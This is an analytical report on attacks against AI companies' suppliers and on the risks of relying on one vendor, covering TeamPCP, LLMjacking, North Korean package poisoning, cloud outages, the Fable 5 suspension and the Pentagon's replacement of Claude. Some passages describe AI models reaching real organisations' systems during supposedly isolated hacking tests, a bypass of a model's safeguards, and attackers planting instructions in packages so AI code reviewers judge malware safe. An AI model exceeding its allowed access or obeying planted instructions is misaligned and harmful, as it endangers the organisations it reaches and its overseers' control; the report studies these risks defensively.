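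An audit of a vendor doesn't show what a customer's own keys can open. Uber decided what Fireworks could read in the environment it had built, and Cursor decided which bucket to share. Both sets of permissions were in the customers' cloud accounts, where an auditor examining Fireworks would have had no reason to look. The auditor also wouldn't have known that the files in Cursor's bucket contained credentials to other Cursor systems. David suggests asking what a vendor holds and what else it can reach. The vendor can answer what it holds, but the customer has to check its own accounts to find out much of what else the vendor can reach.

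## Who carries out these attacks, and what do they gain?

Most attackers that investigators have identified want money. TeamPCP stole credentials in bulk and looked for partners who could sell or exploit them. A North Korean state group poisons popular packages to find cryptocurrency. Other thieves use or resell model access at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking.

### TeamPCP

Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* dates TeamPCP's rise to December 2025, when the group used a flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, to break into servers on a large scale. The attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM followed in March. Sophos thinks the members came from The Com, a worldwide network of mostly English-speaking cybercriminals. Google analyst Austin Larsen told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that TeamPCP is "not a structured criminal crew with a single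 operator" but a community of skilled individuals around one central figure.

In each of the March attacks, the malware encrypted the stolen data with the same public key. SANS Internet Storm Center considers this the strongest evidence that one group, TeamPCP, carried them all out. An imitator who copied the key along with the code couldn't have read the stolen data, because only TeamPCP could decrypt it.

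TeamPCP published the source code of its worm in mid-May, which made similar code much weaker evidence of who carried out an attack. The group also offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used the worm for the biggest supply-chain attack. KrebsOnSecurity reports that contestants earned more points for compromising packages with more downloads. The group said it would buy any useful access they obtained, so the contest was also a way to recruit people to supply that access.

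Within days, somebody published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, many of them from AntV, a set of charting tools. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026) calls this a copycat attack, but ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a record kept by Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy, lists AntV among TeamPCP's victims. The code doesn't show who was responsible, because by then anyone could download it.

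Sources also disagree about who was behind the original Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025. Flare and KrebsOnSecurity attribute it to TeamPCP, while ramimac.me calls that misleading and says the group only borrowed the name. The latter seems more likely, because the earliest TeamPCP post Flare recorded is from November 2025, and Flare's account of the worm's first wave relies partly on a forum user's summary of other people's research.

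### The arrests in Perth

On 26 August 2026, Australian police and the FBI searched homes in Perth and arrested two men, whom the broadcaster ABC named as Ruben Thomson, 21, and Louis Michael Gaebler, 23. According to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, they face 14 charges between them, with a combined maximum of 82 years in prison, although courts often let such sentences run at the same time. Police allege that both were "principal participants" and were paid in cryptocurrency. Neither had been convicted when police announced the charges, and their next court date was 18 September.

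KrebsOnSecurity had traced Thomson in June through email addresses, internet addresses and a password that appeared in both personal and criminal accounts. A 2025 profile in Thomson's name on HackerOne, a site that pays people to report software flaws, used the nickname Deadcatx3, which several security companies had linked to TeamPCP. Any one of these links could be a coincidence or a deliberate false trail, but there are many, and the FBI also describes Thomson as the group's alleged leader.

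In an interview before the arrests, the man KrebsOnSecurity identifies as Thomson said he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and had earned about $20,000 in all. One of the charges against Thomson is dealing with criminal proceeds worth $100,000 or more. Both figures could be right, since someone can handle money without keeping it, but the only source for the $20,000 figure is the suspect himself.

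Police put the damage much higher. ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a transcript of the press conference, gives estimates of more than 1,000 organisations potentially compromised, over half a million stolen credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. Victims' repair costs may run to hundreds of millions of dollars. The first three figures closely match security companies' existing estimates, so they probably aren't a new count. Police had seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and had not finished examining it. The FBI was also investigating other people in several countries.

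### Lapsus$ and the market for stolen data

TeamPCP had more success stealing data than selling it. In May, a GitHub employee installed a poisoned VS Code extension, and TeamPCP copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub confirmed the theft. Flare reports that TeamPCP offered the data for $50,000, then withdrew the listing and passed the data to Lapsus$, which asked for $95,000.

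Lapsus$, the extortion group that claimed to have Mercor's data, also listed data from Checkmarx, the security company that TeamPCP attacked in March. Attempts to sell stolen data may earn nothing, however. Lapsus$ claimed to have used TeamPCP's credentials to take 3 gigabytes of data from the drug company AstraZeneca, but according to OffSeq, a threat-tracking site, it released the archive after failing to sell it.

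TeamPCP also tried ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In March it announced a partnership with Vect, a group that rents out ransomware, and BreachForums, a criminal forum. Vect promised an account to each of the forum's roughly 300,000 members. The SANS Internet Storm Center warned that this could become one of the largest ransomware campaigns it had seen if even a small fraction of the members took part. By 28 April, Vect's website listed two victims from TeamPCP's attacks.

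Sophos says investigators have verified at least one Vect attack that used TeamPCP's stolen credentials, but Flare found no independent confirmation of any. Because of a flaw, Vect's software permanently destroys files larger than 128 kilobytes, so a victim who pays may get nothing back. TeamPCP said it had never used Vect's program, only its own, CipherForce.

### North Korea's package attacks

On 29 July 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*. It linked attacks on four npm packages to the group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and Axios in March 2026. The Axios attack reached OpenAI's app-signing workflow. The attackers compromised debug, chalk and Axios by deceiving trusted maintainers. Few people downloaded the malicious typo-crypto,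 which Amazon thinks was a rehearsal.

Amazon bases this attribution on the attackers' servers, methods and reused code, and has medium confidence in it. It says North Korean groups and ordinary cybercriminals together drove much of the rise in open-source attacks.

Microsoft (2026) has high confidence that Sapphire Sleet carried out a later attack on Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. On 17 June the attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of more than 140 packages, each with an added dependency that imitated a popular date library. They then installed a backdoor on some infected machines. Microsoft had seen Sapphire Sleet use the same backdoor and servers in earlier campaigns, which is better evidence of the group's involvement than a shared technique.

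The Mastra malware checked browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions. Microsoft says the group mainly wants to steal wallets and technology related to cryptocurrency trading. The group may have chosen an AI framework simply because many developers install one, and some of those developers own cryptocurrency.

North Korean operations also go beyond package registries. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign that planted malware directly in projects' public code. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs, roughly twice its total a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). An operative who was hired could have an employee's access without stealing a credential.

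### Who attacked LiteLLM in October?

On 26 October, Martin described the attacker as unidentified. TeamPCP's March attack is not good evidence that it was also responsible in October, because the October attacker got in with a different key, which anyone could have found in the public repository.

A better clue to the motive is that the attacker tested stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious upload, which suggests LLMjacking. Fireworks AI blames its own breach on a group that also does LLMjacking, but many thieves now do this, so a shared motive doesn't show that the two attacks are connected.

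### LLMjacking as a business

The security company Sysdig named LLMjacking in May 2024. By February 2026, its researcher Morin (2026) called it an industrialised crime in *LLMjacking*. A seller puts stolen keys behind a website that works much like an AI gateway. Buyers get a key from the seller, the website forwards their requests to the real model, and the owner of the stolen key gets the bill. Unit 42 calls these websites transfer stations. It also explains that a thief who takes over a company developer's account can create new keys and turn on more models.

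One such marketplace, silver.inc, offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below the official price and accepted PayPal, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* (virtualoplossing, 2026), a repost of a Tom's Hardware story, describes sellers who offer even larger discounts, substitute other models for the ones they advertise, and collect buyers' prompts to sell as training data. For buyers who send private work through such a service, the harm may outweigh the savings.

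Some buyers just want cheap AI. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found advertisements on Telegram and professional-looking websites, and notes that some buyers may not realise they are breaking the provider's terms. Some sellers get access by exploiting free credits and discounts for start-ups rather than by using hacked accounts. Unit 42 warns that rival states could use transfer stations to train their own models cheaply on a leading model's answers. That would explain demand for very large numbers of requests, but Unit 42 presents it only as a possibility.

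Thieves can start using stolen keys within minutes, and one victim ran up nearly $1 million in charges before stopping them, according to Unit 42 figures reported by Smith in *AI Token Jacking*. Reselling all that usage would have brought in $400,000 to $600,000 at silver.inc's discounts, or about $100,000 at 90% off, which is slightly more than Lapsus$ asked for GitHub's internal code. This bill may not be typical, but it suggests why thieves look for AI keys first. They can sell the access bit by bit, without finding a buyer for a stolen archive or persuading a victim to pay a ransom.

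The scale is hard to judge. Truesec, a security company, mentions one operation involving almost 33,000 internet addresses with software for reselling AI access. That figure is a count of machines, so we can't tell from it how many companies' keys they used.

### Observed and feared gains

| Gain | Observed | Unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Resale at large discounts, and one bill of nearly $1 million | How much of the access on sale is stolen |
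| Cryptocurrency | Malware that looks for wallets | How much the package attacks have earned |
| Extortion and data sales | Lapsus$ offering GitHub's data | Whether anyone paid |
| Network access | TeamPCP's offers to buy and share it, and at least one ransomware attack, according to Sophos | How often other criminals have used it |
| Training methods | A breach of Mercor with a limited effect on client information | Whether an intruder got grading rules, or a rival used them |
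| Model weights | Theft of incomplete weights from some Fireworks customers | Theft of a leading developer's complete model |

The Fireworks breach is the closest public case to the theft that worries governments most, in which a rival copies a frontier model and can then run it without safeguards. The detailed record on ramimac.me lists no theft of model weights by TeamPCP. According to the same record, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code in a release, contrary to a rumour that TeamPCP leaked it. That code was for the application, not the model.

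Model weights are harder to steal than passwords because they are much larger. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, over three times the 300 gigabytes in the police estimate. But that estimate is a minimum, and an attacker could use a stolen credential to return for something larger. Companies also have reasons not to announce a theft of weights, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

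### How much difference has AI made?

Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told KrebsOnSecurity that there used to be a large gap between reading about an attack and carrying it out repeatedly, and that language models have "compressed that gap significantly". Eriksen thinks this produces attackers who can do great damage but make careless mistakes, which fits TeamPCP. The group's alleged leader said he would need perhaps another five years of experience to feel comfortable in a legitimate security job. But he had written malware and entered hacking competitions when he was younger, so his skills didn't come from AI alone.

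AI has made some malicious packages harder to recognise. Amazon's researchers used to catch many of them by their poor English, thin documentation or copied code. Attackers can now generate thousands of lines of tidy, well-documented code around a backdoor and make each version different. Amazon also expects more attackers to hide instructions in packages so that AI reviewers judge the code safe.

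CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI. A small team with a good model can therefore get into a leading AI company. But these three were professionals, so the case is weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

The evidence is weaker for the attack that started the March campaign. Many accounts attribute the theft of Trivy's token to the autonomous agent hackerbot-claw, but ramimac.me cites Aqua Security's finding that the agent's behaviour differed from the intruder's. A TeamPCP member separately told Forbes that the group had used an AI agent to trick Aqua's service account into giving it access. Sophos says the member gave no details, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the theft of the token through a badly configured workflow.

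Sceptics can point out that the attackers often didn't need AI, because their victims had left working credentials exposed. Aqua and LiteLLM, for example, both left credentials working after learning of a leak. In May, TeamPCP attacked Checkmarx a second time and changed one of its project descriptions to say that the company "fails to rotate secrets again". The taunt doesn't prove how the group got in, but it is consistent with Checkmarx having left leaked credentials working.

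An attack's speed isn't good evidence that the attacker used AI, either. A worm can publish dozens of packages in minutes with an ordinary script, and TruffleHog could test stolen keys automatically without a language model. LiteLLM's October attacker took 11 days to go from the first stolen token to a malicious release.

In the best-documented attacks on AI companies' suppliers, poor handling of credentials explains how the attackers got in better than AI does. Unrevoked keys don't explain every case, since the Axios attackers deceived a person and TanStack had no stored publishing token to steal. AI probably helped more with writing malware and exploring systems afterwards. Nobody has published a comparison of similar attackers with and without these tools, so how much AI helped is still a guess. Attackers with newer models may also be able to do more than the attacks of early 2026 showed.

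## How does reliance on one vendor go wrong?

A company relies on a vendor if it would struggle to operate without that vendor. How heavily it relies on the vendor depends on how long it could keep working if the vendor vanished today, and on how much money and time it would need to replace it.

The amount a company spends on a vendor is a poor guide to how much it relies on that vendor. It may pay a great deal for storage that it could move elsewhere in a month, and very little for the password-checking service its users need to log in. Reliance also differs from exposure to malware. A malicious release of LiteLLM could steal users' keys within minutes, but if LiteLLM's developers disappeared, existing copies of the software would keep working. Users would eventually have to move because nobody would fix new flaws, but they would have time to choose a replacement.

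For a company that builds its product on somebody else's model, rough answers might look like this:

| If this vendor vanished | The company could keep working for | Replacing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Seconds, until the next request | Switching quickly, then weeks of retesting prompts and filters |
| Cloud host | Minutes | Rebuilding the service elsewhere, if the company has its own copy of the data |
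| Data contractor | Months, with the current product | Finding and checking new experts |
| Maintainers of a package | Months or years, with existing copies | Taking over the repairs or changing packages |
| Chip maker | Years, on chips already installed | Rewriting software and waiting for factories |

A vendor can go offline for a few hours, withdraw one product, get a new owner or make a mistake that affects several customers at once. These problems are more common than a vendor shutting down permanently, which seldom happens.

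### Outages

Amazon's cloud business had a major outage on 20 October 2025. According to Amazon's post-mortem, two copies of a program that automatically maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, one of its databases, interfered with each other and left the address blank. Many other Amazon services use that database, so they failed too. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours. The fault was in one region, Northern Virginia, but companies all over the world run services there. The AI search engine Perplexity went down, and its chief executive publicly named Amazon as the cause.

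On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare stopped many people from reaching ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up pages. A change to the permissions on one of its databases doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that handles visitors' traffic crashed. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude were presumably still running. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but a user who switched from one to the other could have seen the same Cloudflare error page. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and Cloudflare had fixed the remaining problems after just under six.

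Most customers who wanted to bypass Cloudflare that day couldn't log in to change their settings, because Cloudflare's login page used a Cloudflare tool that was also down. When a company estimates how quickly it could leave a vendor, it may be assuming that the vendor's systems will be working.

A shorter outage of about 25 minutes followed on 5 December. Cloudflare caused it while changing its filters to protect customers from the flaw in React that TeamPCP used that month to break into servers. A vendor that serves a large part of the web can protect it within hours of learning about a flaw, but a mistake in that protection can take many sites down at once.

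Most customers can do little except wait during an outage this short, because moving a live service to another host takes longer than three hours unless they have prepared for it.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

A vendor can also withdraw a product that is working normally. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter required the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

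The government used export controls, laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of those laws to control access to an AI model. The government hadn't published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on a type of letter it had earlier used to block sales of advanced chips to China. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

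An ordinary contract with Anthropic would not have protected a customer against such an order. Buying the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft did not help either. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of those three clouds regained access later than Anthropic's direct customers.

The government imposed the restrictions after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, provides much of its computing power, and sells Claude to its own cloud customers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass exposed only minor software flaws, which weaker models could also find. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked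 the White House to lift the restrictions.

The government lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added a stricter filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 performed worse than before.

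The suspension probably did less damage than it might have later in the year. Anthropic had released both models only three days earlier, so few companies could have rebuilt a product around them, and customers could go back to an older Claude model the same evening. The suspension was harder on partners using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software, a task at which Anthropic said it was better than any other model. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including partners abroad.

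Customers can't easily judge how likely another such order is. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's arrangements since June as a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework behind the system, and it was unclear which models were covered.

### How long did the Pentagon take to replace Claude?

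The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides an unusually good measure of how long it takes to replace a vendor, because the Pentagon set itself a public deadline. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass spying on Americans or to run lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

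Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a company's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says no American company had received the designation before. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

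That period ended on 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the classified work was still due to move by October. The move seems to have been finished by 13 October. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that the model had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so Sankar has an interest in describing a smooth change. Even on his account, the Pentagon, one of the world's largest organisations, needed between six and seven months to replace a model that its leaders wanted to remove.

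The department also seems to have needed Claude in the meantime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Classified systems are slower to change because new software needs security approval. A start-up could switch much faster, but it would have fewer people to do the work.

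Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and in mid-November the courts still disagreed about the designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin thought the Pentagon's continued interest in working with Anthropic was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it.

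On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

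The majority's concern about relying on a vendor applies well beyond the armed forces. Any company that uses a hosted model is subject to the provider's acceptable-use rules, which the provider can enforce by refusing requests or closing the account. A filter may flag the ordinary work of a hospital or a security firm as suspicious, as happened to some coders using Fable 5.

The effects also reach companies that had no part in the dispute. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that military contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no military project uses it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

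### Windsurf: when the supplier is also a competitor

Anthropic has also cut a customer's access by choice. In June 2025, with less than five days' notice, it withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding assistant. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

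Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude. It stopped offering the affected models to free users, discounted Google's Gemini, and let customers connect to Claude with their own Anthropic keys. Using their own keys kept Claude available to customers but required them to give another vendor a valuable credential. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, the AI company Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude.

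Windsurf survived when Anthropic cut its access to Claude because it already supported several models, but many of its users had come for Claude, and a rival with direct access could still offer it. Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, so it was both Windsurf's supplier and its competitor even before OpenAI showed interest in buying Windsurf. Many AI applications also depend on a model provider that competes with them.

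### A vendor changes hands

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data contractor Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Scale kept its tools, its contracts and most of its staff, and its customers didn't lose any service. But its other customers were now sending their training plans to a company partly owned by a competitor.

Google was Scale's largest customer and, according to Reuters, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Within days of Meta's investment, Reuters reported that Google intended to leave and was talking to Scale's rivals. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, but said it had been reducing the work for months, so the investment doesn't explain every departure. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff.

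By the test above, these customers didn't rely heavily on Scale. A data contractor's work is fairly easy to move, because other contractors can also recruit doctors and lawyers, and the big developers were already using several contractors. But customers who left couldn't take back the information they had already sent, so they had to trust Scale's promise to keep it from Meta.

Changing contractors also concentrated the work again. Mercor, one of the rivals that grew after the deal, had several of the largest developers as clients by the time it was breached in March 2026.

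### Four developers, one testing company

In May 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be isolated. All four developers had used the same testing company, Irregular. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate systems at once.

Irregular called the first three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its test machines were connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. OpenAI called this a misconfiguration, and Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with Irregular.

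Developers have few alternatives to Irregular, a small company in Tel Aviv, for advanced testing of their models. 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes the head of a software start-up who considers Irregular one of the few organisations able to run such tests. The same person names only two others, METR and Apollo Research. If Irregular shut down, the developers' products would keep running, but testing of their next models might be delayed.

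Anthropic says it was examining data from the tests when it noticed that Claude might have reached the internet, and that it then told Irregular, the vendor, which apparently hadn't discovered the problem itself. If Anthropic hadn't looked, the other three might have learned of their own incidents much later.

The four developers also disclosed the incidents separately. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four in late July, about two months after the tests. Anthropic announced its incidents at the end of July, OpenAI and Meta followed in early August, and Google didn't confirm its own until 18 September. When Martin asked on 7 August whether any more clients were affected, Irregular wouldn't say, although it later said it had already told Google.

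Constantin says news coverage treated the incidents as separate failures at different companies, although the link to Irregular was public by early August. In Constantin's view, the pattern is better evidence of how developers manage suppliers than of what their models can do. This convincingly explains why four developers had the same accident. But the open connection doesn't explain what the models did once they were online, and Irregular wasn't behind every such incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that in August OpenAI disclosed a second incident, which involved tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

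A less obvious mistake could do more harm. If a shared tester's exercises were not hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability, several developers could release their models in the mistaken belief that they lacked it. The developers might take their matching results as confirmation, much as readers took the matching victim counts for the March archive as independent evidence.

### Chips

Almost every AI company relies on Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, and on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. In the three months to October 2025, Nvidia sold $51.2 billion of data-centre products. Estimates from that year usually put its share of the AI chip market at well over three-quarters. TSMC earned about 70% of the revenue from making chips to other companies' designs, according to the research firm TrendForce, and analysts commonly estimate that it makes about 90%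 of the most advanced chips.

Developers can reduce their reliance on Nvidia and still depend on TSMC. Nvidia's competitors include Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips, and AMD, which sells chips to anyone. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so it relies less on Nvidia than most developers do, but TSMC makes all three kinds. A company that changes chip designer will usually get its new chips from the same factories, many of which are in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory.

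A shutdown at a chip maker would disrupt AI services unusually slowly but would be unusually hard to work around. If Nvidia or TSMC stopped work tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep running, and users might notice nothing for months. Developers would be unable to expand, though, and worn-out chips would become very hard to replace.

Nobody can end this reliance quickly, partly because of software. Programmers have been writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, since 2007. The common frameworks for building models now run on other chips too, but developers still have to rewrite and retune any code they optimised for Nvidia's.

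Building an advanced chip factory takes years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, using a process older than its best in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but a designer has to adapt a chip to each manufacturer's process, which can take a year or more. All three manufacturers buy their most advanced chip-printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

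### The case for one vendor

Companies often choose to rely on one vendor because large orders earn discounts and engineers have to learn only one system. Staying with one hosted model also avoids rework, since prompts and filters that work well on one model may need weeks of adjustment for another.

Relying on one vendor can also be safer. A small security team can study one supplier's settings and logs more closely than it can study those of ten. Each new supplier adds a set of credentials to protect and a company whose employees an attacker can deceive. For example, Cursor's users installed a tampered extension because Cursor had given a storage key to Fireworks. Services within one cloud can often authenticate to each other with temporary credentials, whereas connecting two vendors more often means storing a long-lived key with one of them.

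The gateway attacks support this argument particularly well. Companies install LiteLLM largely to use several model providers or to switch between them easily. A company with one provider can send its requests there directly and doesn't need a server that holds keys for several. Some LiteLLM users lost keys through software they had adopted partly to avoid depending on any one provider.

A big vendor can also afford security work that few of its start-up customers could. Amazon, for example, has researchers who track North Korean groups through package registries. The most capable attackers may concentrate on big vendors because so much is stored there. But start-ups that run their own servers are attacked too, as the unprotected LiteLLM gateways showed.

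These arguments are stronger for theft than for outages or withdrawal. For a company with a few engineers and a product that can be offline for an afternoon, theft is probably the bigger worry, so one well-secured vendor may be the better choice. A hospital that needs an answer at any hour has more reason to pay for a second vendor. Even if a product is withdrawn, customers may be able to switch to another from the same vendor. When Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic's customers could use an older Claude model with their existing accounts and keys, though this would not have helped if the order had covered the whole company.

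## Does using several vendors reduce the risk?

Using a second vendor makes a company less likely to be left with no working service. It also makes data theft more likely, because there are now two places to steal the data from.

### Outages

Suppose a company can send its requests to either of two model providers, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative.

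If two vendors are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, the second is down for 1% of the time that the first is down. Both are therefore down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause they share, such as a cloud company that hosts both. That cause takes both down for 0.1% of the time. Each provider is also down for another 0.9% of the time for reasons of its own, and these periods overlap by chance for 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time, or about 0.008%. In total, both are down at once for about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, which is roughly eleven times as long as with independent failures.

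In this example, the second provider is worth having because it cuts downtime from 88 hours a year to nine and a half. The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each provider's downtime but more than nine-tenths of the time when both are down. A third provider with the same weakness would save only about 43 minutes a year, so the company would then gain more by removing the shared cause than by adding vendors.

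Common-cause failures like this have already happened, as when Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 cut people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. The shared cause can also be a cloud provider such as Amazon, a software library such as Starlette, or a government order like the one that withdrew Fable 5. One provider's failure could also overload another if all its customers switch within minutes.

Customers can't always tell when two vendors' products share a source of failure. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a customer using both Composer 2 and Moonshot's own model could have thought they were unrelated. One could go down without the other,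 because they can run on different machines, but they might well share blind spots.

The European Central Bank has a similar concern about banks. It found that the same AI technology can expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

### Leaks

To see the effect on secrecy, suppose that three vendors hold the same data and each has a 5% chance of a breach in any year, which is again an illustrative figure. The chance that all three avoid a breach that year is 0.95³, or about 86%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 14%, compared with 5% for a single vendor.

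| Vendors (all figures illustrative) | None works, independent failures | None works, a tenth of downtime shared | At least one leaks the data in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 14% |

Using vendors that fail independently helps with outages but makes a leak more likely, because a thief needs to breach only one of them. If a single weakness caused every breach, the three vendors would all leak together or not at all, and the yearly chance of a leak would stay at 5%. Choosing vendors with different clouds, code and staff therefore gives a thief more separate chances.

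Each vendor's security also matters. If a company's main vendor has a 1% yearly chance of a breach and its backup vendor has a 5% chance, giving both the same data raises the yearly chance of a breach about sixfold, to roughly 6%.

If the company instead gives each of the three vendors a different third of its data, the chance of some leak is still 14%, but each breach exposes only a third of the data. The average loss over many years is the same as with one vendor. The chance of losing everything in the same year falls to 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Dividing the data is therefore worthwhile for a training method that is valuable only as a whole, but it doesn't help customers whose passport scans are in the stolen third.

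### The gateway problem

A company that uses several model providers needs a way to route each request to one that is working. Many companies use an AI gateway for this, which makes them dependent on the gateway instead of a single model provider. The attacks on LiteLLM, one such gateway, showed that a compromised gateway can put a company's keys for every provider at risk at once.

The gateway also adds its own downtime. In the illustrative example with a shared cause, the two providers leave the company without a model 0.11% of the time. If the gateway is down more than about 0.9% of the time, the company would have less downtime using one provider directly.

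A gateway can also cause problems while it is still running. In July 2026 a fault in LiteLLM doubled or tripled some teams' daily spending, and none of their requests failed. It affected people who used Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models.

A coding assistant resends the whole conversation with each request. If the beginning matches an earlier request, the provider can reuse its stored work on that part (a "cache") and charge a tenth of the normal price for it. Everything after the first difference costs full price or more.

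On 28 May, Claude Code started adding system messages, which are instructions from the program, in the middle of conversations. Older Claude models on Bedrock rejected them. Claude Code uses a model's name to determine what it can accept, so when a company's gateway offered an older model under a different name, Claude Code treated it as the newest kind. One of LiteLLM's customers got around the errors by moving all the system messages to the start of the conversation, and LiteLLM released this change to everyone on 4 July.

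The errors stopped, but about once every three turns a new system message now changed the start of the conversation, and the provider had to reprocess almost everything after it. According to LiteLLM's post-mortem, the cache hit rate for customers who reported the problem fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. At the prices listed there, that would make the input text 3.4 to 4.5 times as expensive, assuming customers paid the lower rate for storing text that missed the cache. The total bill rose less, presumably because it also covers the model's answers, which caching doesn't make cheaper.

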